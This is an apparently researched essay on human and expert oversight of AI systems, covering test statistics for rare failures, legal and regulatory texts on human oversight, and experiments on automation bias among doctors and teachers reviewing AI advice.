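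This role is narrower than the one Gren and Dobslaw give to experts, who decide how the system should behave and maintain it after launch. Here the expert designs the system's tests. For the leave assistant, she might write a trick test in which an employee insists that their manager has already approved extra leave, but someone else would have decided what the assistant is for.

Bousetouane tested agents in four fields and compared a large judging model with a small one. Their overall scores were within 0.4 points of each other in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, the small model gave a customer-support agent 9.0 and the large one gave it 6.6. How strictly the expert's standards are applied therefore depends on the judging model. The experiments did not vary the expert's preparation, so they can't show how much it contributed.

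### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the assistant answers all 300 of the specialists' test questions correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, it answers *n* randomly and independently drawn questions without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, it would answer all 300 correctly just under 5% of the time. A perfect score is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 2%, but weak evidence against a rate of 0.5%.

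The convention is to report the 95% upper bound, which is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 6% after 50 clean cases and 1% after 300.

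The number of cases needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate to this standard takes 299 cases without a failure, and that ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000. Ruling out a 0.01% rate takes about 30,000, far more than a few leave specialists could mark. If a mistake would be both rare and disastrous, a restriction that makes it impossible is more useful than a test that finds no failures.

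The bound applies only if the test cases are a random sample of the questions the system will face. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes debug testing, which is meant to find faults, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. It compares them to driving lessons, where an instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres she finds hardest, and a driving test, where an examiner judges how she will drive on ordinary roads.

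Testing with hand-picked edge cases is debug testing. The specialists might write 300 questions about twins, adoption and leave taken abroad, while a third of employees ask whether their vacation days will lapse. If no test covers that question, the assistant could pass all 300 and still give a third of employees the wrong answer. Kaur shows mathematically that passing every test places no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test cases to real use.

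Hand-picked cases can also make a system look worse than it is. If the assistant fails 30 of 300 deliberately difficult questions, it will not necessarily give 10% of employees wrong answers. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years, on average. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

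Accuracy depends on the mix of questions as much as on the system. Zhao describes an evaluation in which the model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A service using the model would be right about 87% of the time if it received nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, and about 59% if the proportions were reversed.

Experts can still use difficult cases to estimate reliability if they know how common those cases are. They can test such cases more often than they occur, then give each result less weight so that the total reflects real use. A company may find it simpler to keep two sets of questions, one that experts choose to expose faults and one drawn at random from real questions. The random set may also reveal faults. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on autonomous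 vehicles, cites research in which sampling from real use sometimes found more bugs than directed testing.

Before launch, the leave specialists could draw test questions from last year's emails to HR. These wouldn't perfectly match what employees ask the system, since people may ask a machine things they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. Employees' phrasing can also affect accuracy. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If the specialists tidy up the emails before testing, they may remove the phrasing that causes failures.

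Repeated testing also requires a fresh sample of questions after each fix. If the assistant fails one question in a random sample of 300, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 1.6%. The developers can fix that fault and run the same 300 questions again, but a clean second run does not bring the bound back to 1%, because they have adjusted the system to those questions. The same problem arises in Gren and Dobslaw's three to five cycles if the experts reuse one set of tests throughout.

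The cases also have to be independent. Kaur points out that an expert who asks 100 questions in one session, each prompted by the last answer, has run one trial. By the same reasoning, each of Bousetouane's 25-turn conversations is one trial. Different versions of the same question also provide less information than separate questions. If the 300 questions were 30 basic questions in ten versions each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between the results for versions of the same question, they would provide as much information as about 158 independent questions. That estimate uses a standard correction that Kaur describes as approximate, and it raises the bound to about 1.9%.

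Even a sound result can go out of date. Zhao recommends that anyone who claims a system is reliable state the version, the users, what counts as a failure and which changes would require a new assessment. In his example, a company accepts a billing assistant only if the company is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations will contain a serious failure. About 120 conversations without a serious failure would meet that standard. For the leave assistant, a new policy or a new version of the underlying model could make last spring's result irrelevant.

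### Questions the experts did not foresee

The value of experts' preparation depends on how many real questions it covers. Let *u* be the share of questions outside that coverage, *a* the error rate inside it and *b* the error rate outside it. The overall error rate is:

(1 − *u*)*a* + *ub*

Suppose experts did not prepare for 10% of questions, and the assistant gets 20% of these uncovered questions wrong but only 1% of covered ones. Of 1,000 answers, 900 concern covered questions and include 9 errors, while the other 100 include 20. More than two thirds of the 29 errors therefore come from uncovered questions.

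Experts may learn little about this problem from their tests. If they sample only from questions they have prepared for, 300 cases without an error put a limit on *a* but do not measure *u* or *b*. A random sample of 300 real questions would contain about nine wrong answers on average, so the company would almost certainly notice the problem.

Expert preparation can also make output review more manageable. Suppose the assistant sends only its drafts on uncovered questions to a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors. She removes 12 of the 20 errors in those drafts, leaving 17 wrong answers across all questions. The table compares this arrangement with others. For simplicity, it omits right answers that a reviewer changes into wrong ones, although the residual-error formula for output review includes them.

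| Arrangement, per 1,000 answers | Errors on covered questions | Errors on uncovered questions | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Reviewer reads the 100 uncovered answers and catches 60% of errors | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Same, but the assistant recognises only half of the uncovered questions | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Reviewer reads all 1,000 answers and catches 60% of errors | 3.6 | 8 | about 12 |
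| Reviewer reads all 1,000 answers but catches only 30% of errors | 6.3 | 14 | about 20 |

Reading every answer gives the best result if the reviewer stays equally alert, but it gives her ten times as much to read. If the extra work halves her detection rate, reading only the uncovered answers is better.

The weak point is the assumption that the assistant recognises uncovered questions. Experts can tell it to pass on questions about two policies because they have anticipated them. If nobody anticipated a question, there may be no instruction to flag it, and the assistant may answer as fluently as usual. Monitoring reduces *u*, the uncovered share, over time. If the specialists halved it to 5%, the assistant would make about 20 errors in 1,000 answers without any reviewer.

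### Knowledge that experts cannot write down

Experts may be unable to write down everything they know. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge that people can't put into words tacit. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his best-known statement of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell", from *The Tacit Dimension*. An experienced leave specialist may sense from the wording of an email that an employee is really asking whether her job is safe. If the specialist can't explain how she knew, she can't write a rule for it in a specification.

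This objection has a long history in AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, developers built "expert systems", programs that drew conclusions from a store of facts and rules. They got the rules by interviewing specialists, which was so slow and difficult that the field called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. One practitioner recalls in a blog post, *Tacit Knowledge* (2010), that experts could solve tough problems but formalising their knowledge for machines was much harder. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised the attempt to codify expertise as early as 1972, according to another blog post, *Tacit knowledge* (2009).

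Kurt Fenstermacher gave two replies in a 2005 paper, whose abstract appears in *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?* The first is that somebody else may be able to formally represent what an expert knows but cannot explain. The second is that a computer may be able to do the same task differently, without copying the expert's knowledge. Language models are some evidence for the second reply, since they handle many tasks for which nobody has written down the rules.

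In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, the management professor Michael A. Santoro argues that if the cues people use are systematic enough to guide them, developers can and should build those cues into the model. He imagines a system that looks for possible terrorist threats. A white van means little by itself, but officers may notice a suspicious combination of driving pattern, place and time. His argument is persuasive for cues that recur, but less so for an unprecedented case, where the officer may be relying on something that no earlier example contains.

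Experts can also help without stating a rule. A leave specialist can often recognise and correct a tactless answer even if she cannot define a tactful one, and the developers can keep her corrected version as an example. Gren and Dobslaw's dialogue relies partly on this, because it gives experts concrete cases to react to. But people's standards can change as they see more outputs, so the dialogue does not capture experts' knowledge permanently.

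The modern bottleneck is experts' time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that testing requires experts to write reference answers, define prohibited topics and interpret borderline outputs, and that an organisation may have few people who can do this. To reduce the load, it proposes turning each expert session into many reusable tests and having software pick out unusual outputs for experts to read. The development team in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) resorted to data augmentation when it had too little data from experts.

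Gren and Dobslaw acknowledge that experts will have more work at first and less later. They also have trouble finding people who know the field and can manage a set of software tests. They want HR and finance departments to recruit such people, and developers to build tools that require no programming. A company with two leave specialists may therefore be unable to follow the framework properly, even if it agrees with it.

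### Deciding before the consequences are known

Early decisions have another limit, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so established that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's dilemma applies to experts who set an AI system's limits before anyone has used it.

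Santoro still argues for deciding early. If a police dispatch system sends too many officers to minority neighbourhoods, he says, overriding individual recommendations does not fix the cause, which lies in the training data, in what the model uses as a sign of risk and in how its designers weighed efficiency against fairness. He also thinks that late human intervention is often too slow and inconsistent for a crisis. When a system fails, he would ask why its designers did not anticipate the failure. Collingridge would answer that sometimes they could not have anticipated it. Santoro partly allows for this, since he still wants managers to watch the results for unintended consequences.

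The dilemma is milder when a system remains easy to change. The specialists can correct a policy document in the leave assistant in an afternoon, and the framework includes a monitoring stage so that they can find out when a correction is needed. It would be harder to reverse a decision to close the company's HR help desk because the assistant answers most questions. If the specialists later discovered that one kind of question must go to a person, there might be nobody left to take it. Experts therefore have most reason to be cautious about decisions that would leave them unable to correct other decisions.

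### Which experts, and what if they disagree?

Experts often disagree about their own field. Gren and Dobslaw found that testing a system often exposed conflicting interpretations of company policy among senior experts. Their framework requires the experts to settle the conflict before the system can use the material, unless one person clearly owns the subject. They count this as a benefit because the organisation ends up with an agreed position. Employees benefit too, since they might otherwise get different answers from different people in HR.

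Experts can agree and still be wrong. A clerk who misreads the carry-over rule affects only the answers she handles, but if the specialists put the same misreading into the specification, the assistant repeats it to everyone, and their own tests will mark it as correct. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a method that turns a small group's judgements into an automatic reward for training AI agents. It acknowledges that any blind spot in the group can spread into the trained system, and so recommends validating the rubric again whenever the panel of experts changes.

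When the experts cannot agree, a company can keep the question open. The leave specialists could record both readings of an ambiguous rule and send questions about it to a person until management or a court decides. People then have more questions to handle, but the system does not present a disputed answer as settled.

The choice of experts also affects what a system treats as correct. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications that described the development of machine-learning systems and referred to experts or non-experts. Fifty-one gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert. When researchers named or implied a basis, it was most often profession or education. Díaz and Smith searched only titles and included only publications in English, so their review covers only part of the field.

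The review also shows that this research fell far short of expert-in-the-loop oversight as its advocates describe it. Experts mostly supplied data, labelled it, explained facts about their field or tried out the finished system. Díaz and Smith found only four instances of experts helping with problem formulation, which means deciding what an algorithm should predict and how people should use it. Experts took part in more than one phase of development in just 18 publications.

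People with formal qualifications can lack relevant knowledge. Díaz and Smith cite a study in which social-work graduate students and members of the local community labelled Twitter posts that might predict violence. The community members noticed details about gang interactions that the students missed. Similarly, the leave specialists know the company's policy, but an employee who has recently returned from parental leave may know better which questions new parents ask. She could help the specialists find questions that aren't yet covered, even if she should not decide the answers.

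## Legal texts and standards: what they ask of reviewers and of developers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives separate duties to the company that develops an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Most of these duties concern systems the Act classes as "high-risk", which include programs for screening job applicants and the AI in many medical devices. The parental-leave assistant is probably not high-risk as long as it only explains company policy.

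### What the provider settles before use

Article 9 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and update the analysis with data collected after release. It should remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

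Suppose the provider of the applicant-ranking program finds that the program marks down people who have taken parental leave. The provider could retrain the model to ignore gaps in employment, which would be a design measure. If that only partly worked, the provider could have the program send every application with such a gap to a recruiter, and describe the problem in the instructions.

The provider also has to test the system before selling it, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The Act does not set the thresholds. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider initially makes that judgment. A provider that tolerated a 5% failure rate would need only 59 random tests without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, compared with 299 for a 1% rate.

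Article 9 does not require EITL, because it lets the provider choose who does this work. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, advises providers to involve experts and external stakeholders "when relevant", but recitals help courts interpret a law and create no duties of their own. A provider could therefore have the whole risk analysis for the ranking program written by engineers who have never hired anyone.

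The provider uses the instructions for use to tell deployers what it has learned about the system. Under Article 13, these must include the intended purpose, the accuracy that deployers can expect, foreseeable circumstances that could lower it, and the measures for human oversight. Most of this information is about how the provider tested and limited the system. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A recruiter may therefore learn that the ranking is less accurate for applicants who trained abroad, but not why the program ranked one of them fortieth.

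### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use, but much of the work falls to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They also need the power to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. How far these measures go depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

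The oversight Article 14 requires is mostly not HITL in the strict sense, because outputs may take effect without anyone approving them. In Baum and Laux's terms, the overseer is usually a switch. Article 14 requires a gate only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not bind police, border, migration and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

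Article 14's provision on automation bias is based on a psychological finding. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe it as a duty on providers to enable awareness of the bias. This is a modest aim, because a recruiter who knows about automation bias can still accept the program's ranking when she is tired. Article 14 also sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must detect errors.

Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. This roughly matches two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, since authority gives a reviewer causal power and competence gives her epistemic access. Support could include enough time to read each application, but the Act does not specify how much time is enough. It also does not specify whether a competent overseer of the ranking program needs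 to understand recruitment or the software.

Article 26 also covers problems that no single output would reveal. Deployers must monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The logs could show, for example, that the ranking program keeps marking down the same group. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

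### The delay to the AI Act

As of December 2026, none of these four articles applies yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the applicant-ranking program, and on 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and they became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products (*Article 113*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

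The legislators set new dates because, they said, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Council described the dates as a "fixed timeline" in an announcement that the EU's diplomatic service republished as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model after that date without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design.

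The amendments also weakened an existing duty on providers and deployers of all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

For medical devices and some other products, the Commission can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act where sectoral law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Manufacturers' obligations under the Act are therefore partly undecided, which gives the medical regulators' principles more weight.

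### Medical devices: expertise throughout the product's life

In October 2021, the regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) built on them in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), according to the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. The IMDRF document contains ten principles. It is a "call to action" to regulators and standards bodies and does not bind manufacturers by itself.

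The opening principle is close to EITL. Manufacturers should understand a device's intended use, including its place in clinical work, its benefits and its risks to patients. They should draw on multidisciplinary expertise throughout the product's life, and that expertise should inform the intended use. Expertise also matters when they choose a reference standard, the answer against which they score the device. If a device looks for tumours on scans, they have to decide whether the correct answer is one radiologist's opinion, a panel's opinion or a biopsy result.

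Under the seventh principle, manufacturers should assess how well the clinician and the device perform together "rather than just the device in isolation", and consider users' skills and their potential to rely too much on the device. Testing the two together would show whether a device that finds 95% of tumours by itself does better or worse in a busy clinic, where the result also depends on which of its findings the radiologist accepts. The principles do not set a minimum level of performance for the pair.

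After release, manufacturers should monitor the device and manage the risks of retraining it. IMDRF also warns that a manufacturer using generative AI may build its device on a general-purpose model that another company controls. If that company changes the model, the manufacturer's tests could go out of date.

### NIST's "map" function

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is revising its voluntary risk framework for organisations in any field. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Most organisations would start with govern, which sets up policies and responsibilities, then move to map, which establishes what a system is for and what could go wrong.

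In the map function, an organisation documents the intended purpose, the users, the setting, the relevant laws and the possible harms. The people doing this should have "broad domain and user experience expertise", and the organisation should record their participation. It should also document the limits of the system's knowledge, and define and assess the proficiency of the system's operators and the process for human oversight. It then has enough information to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

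NIST's *Map*, a page of practical suggestions, advises organisations to consider whether something other than AI would do the job better. It also suggests they set a maximum tolerable risk, above which they will not deploy the system, and keep the decision independent of anyone's financial or reputational interest in it. For the leave assistant, the alternative might be a clearer leave policy with a page of worked examples. Neither a clerk who reviews drafts nor a specialist who writes test questions would normally be able to propose such an alternative.

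The framework involves domain experts early but gives them no veto. A company could invite its leave specialists to a meeting, record their attendance and ignore their advice. In the later measure function, the organisation consults domain experts on its regular assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company that tolerates more risk can therefore consult them less.

### UK law: when a human is meaningfully involved

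In UK data protection law, a reviewer's involvement determines whether the special rules on automated decisions apply. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules cover such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, as rejecting a job application may.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed these rules from 5 February 2026. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law used to prohibit such decisions, with narrow exceptions, and now generally allows them with safeguards. An organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

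Suppose an employer uses the ranking program to reject the bottom half of applicants. If a recruiter only clicks to confirm the list, the decision is still solely automated and the applicants get the safeguards. If she considers each application properly, these rules don't apply. The employer therefore has a reason to describe her review as meaningful even if it isn't.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, for consultation in March 2026. According to an article on the website of the legal directory Chambers, the regulator expects employers to make human involvement active and genuine. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. A reviewer with these powers is a HITL reviewer in the strict sense.

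The ICO's (2026) draft impact assessment for the guidance mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. Such an employer may wrongly believe that the rules do not cover its decisions, and so deny applicants both the safeguards and a real review.

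The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Text | Before use | At output | Is domain expertise required? | Is a result guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider manages risks, tests against thresholds and writes instructions. | Overseers can override or stop the system. Two people confirm each remote biometric match, with exceptions. | Overseers need "competence", which the articles do not define. A recital advises involving experts in development "when relevant". | No. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". |
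| **IMDRF principles** (not binding) | The manufacturer defines the intended use and tests the device together with its users. | No approval step. Users get information about limits and, as far as possible, the basis for an output. | Yes, throughout the product's life. | No. The principles set no level of performance. |
| **NIST framework** (voluntary) | The organisation documents purpose, context and risks, then decides whether to go ahead. | The organisation defines its own oversight process. | Yes, when establishing the context. | No. The organisation sets its own risk tolerance. |
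| **UK rules on automated decisions** (binding) | General data protection duties apply. These rules prescribe no role for experts in design. | Either a person is meaningfully involved, or the safeguards apply. | The statutory definition does not mention it. | No particular accuracy. People can contest solely automated decisions. |

### Objections to relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms. An agency can point to its human reviewer instead of defending the algorithm, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithm causes.

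Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review both through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. Of the four texts in the table, the medical-device principles come closest to his demand for evidence, because they call for manufacturers to test people and device together. Organisations following NIST's framework should also assess their oversight process, but they can do so privately and by their own standards.

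The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises a related argument by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II. He argues that most clinicians, though they know medicine, lack the time and the expertise in AI to evaluate medical AI. In one of his examples, an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease.

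Even a skilled radiologist would have trouble discovering that fault by reading one X-ray at a time, because it shows up when somebody compares results across hospitals. The example is therefore evidence against the common assumption that expert reviewers can judge a system just because they know the field. It also supports the medical regulators' demand that test data be independent of the training data, including by coming from different hospitals.

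While clinicians remain in the loop, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give them clear and limited roles, with training and continued monitoring. In the long term, he wants developers to test systems with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples of the results. If a system proved safe under those conditions, clinics with few specialists could use it too. Even a system that passes this demanding test will meet unusual patients, and random audits would find some of its mistakes only after those patients had received the wrong treatment.

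Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026) that this form of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. For example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

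The endocrinologist has relevant expertise and the authority to override that Article 14 calls for, but she is not protected from the consequences of using them. A hospital could require the same paperwork whether she accepts or overrides the system's output, or arrange a second opinion. It would have more difficulty changing who is liable, because that depends on medical negligence law.

Toro-Tobon and his colleagues write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not go that far, and regulators can fairly reply that they treat review as one of several safeguards. The Act directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Price himself writes that the FDA requires many AI systems to meet safety and efficacy standards before sale,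 and that hospitals then test them locally.

Both layers are needed because each can catch mistakes the other misses. Tests at several hospitals could have exposed the flaw in the pneumonia algorithm, while a doctor at the bedside may know about an old operation that explains a strange shadow on the X-ray.

This defence works only where the other layers exist. The BMJ article points out that emergency departments often use unregulated risk scores that hospitals developed themselves, and that the generative AI used in general practice is often a general-purpose product outside medical regulation. According to Price, smaller hospitals may lack the staff to test a system and so rely on their clinicians. A doctor at such a hospital who uses an unregulated tool may be the only person checking it.

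## Controlled experiments: experts checking AI answers

Most experiments that test expert reviewers with planted errors have involved doctors. These experiments are relevant to whether an office clerk or a leave specialist should review the parental-leave assistant's answers, because a company that picks the specialist expects her knowledge to help her catch more errors.

### A reliable system that begins to fail

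In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents working under supervision and only 11 were experienced doctors.

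The instructions gave the system's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers set it to 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and 0% for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The task had only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

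Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly over the four blocks, and from the second block on it was higher than the accuracy of the final answers, so participants would have done better without the AI. Yet those who answered first lost confidence in their own diagnoses faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest tentatively that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

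The first block also shows that reviewing a good system can add errors. The AI alone would have made 10 errors in 100, but participants using it made about 19. Even if they caught none of its mistakes, they must have changed nearly 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. If they caught 58% of its mistakes, as in the last block, they changed about 16% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, review reduces errors only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

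The experiment compressed a malfunction into 40 recordings. These were always in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. In a clinic, doctors could also have examined the patient. Experience made no difference to the results, but 11 experienced doctors are too few to show that it never does.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Schlicker and colleagues had expected the failing system to mislead participants less if they answered before seeing the AI's answer. In the last block, those participants got 52% correct, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. That block had only ten recordings, with 24 people in each group, and the groups did not differ significantly over the whole experiment. The results are stronger evidence that answering first did not help than that it did harm.

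In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) found that trainee teachers did benefit from answering first. Yan randomly assigned 240 students at a Chinese university to three groups, one of which worked without AI. Participants in the other two each read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate mistake. For example, one described a pupil as not engaged because she rarely spoke in class, although her notes and completed work suggested otherwise.

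When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who had answered first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason. They were also much less likely to copy the recommendation completely. When the recommendation was good, the order made no significant difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest disadvantage to answering first. The right answers were those that a panel of seven experts had agreed on.

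The results differed, possibly because trainees who had already chosen a reason could compare it with the AI's. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could only compare their verdict with the AI's, which they had been told was almost always right. But the trainees were not yet experts, so Yan's result may not apply to experts.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who saw an AI's analysis before making a diagnosis with doctors who saw it afterward. The 70 doctors, all in the United States, had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. The second group worked alone with ordinary reference sources, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. The study's senior author,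 Eric Horvitz, was Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

Doctors scored 75% on average before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards, while those who saw its analysis first scored 85%. The gap between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The AI's own average was 87%, which did not differ significantly from either group's. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI helped the doctors, but not that doctors using the AI did better than the AI alone. Consulting the AI also made some answers worse. Among doctors who answered before consulting it, scores on the diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, although nobody had planted errors in the AI's answers.

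Having doctors answer first had an unexpected drawback in this trial, because they pasted their answers into the AI before it gave its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. This happened even though the model had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

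Few other researchers have tested the order. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* and found only one that had. Clinicians in that study did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

First answers may still help the organisation, even when they do not help the person giving them. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on 26% of recordings if it were 90% accurate, and on 80% if it were always wrong. A hospital that logged first answers could notice that rise in disagreement even if no individual doctor did. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions.

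### Does it matter that the wrong advice comes from an AI?

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

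Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or other sources. Half of the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations. For the rest, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which version each participant had been offered scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

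Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, while those given some wrong ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger, because half of the second group's recommendations were correct. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

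In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. No group received the same wrong diagnoses from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial cannot show whether participants deferred to the AI in particular or would have deferred to any plausible source. The patient is misdiagnosed either way, but the remedy may differ. A course on the weaknesses of AI makes most sense if people trust machines more than they would trust a colleague who made the same mistake.

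*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) addresses that question directly in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise that had already received 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were right. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5, and asked for the teacher's own mark.

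| Initial mark of 5 | Average distance from the correct mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Does the label make a significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low (correct mark is 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | Yes, about 0.3 points after adjustment |
| Too high (correct mark is 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points | No |

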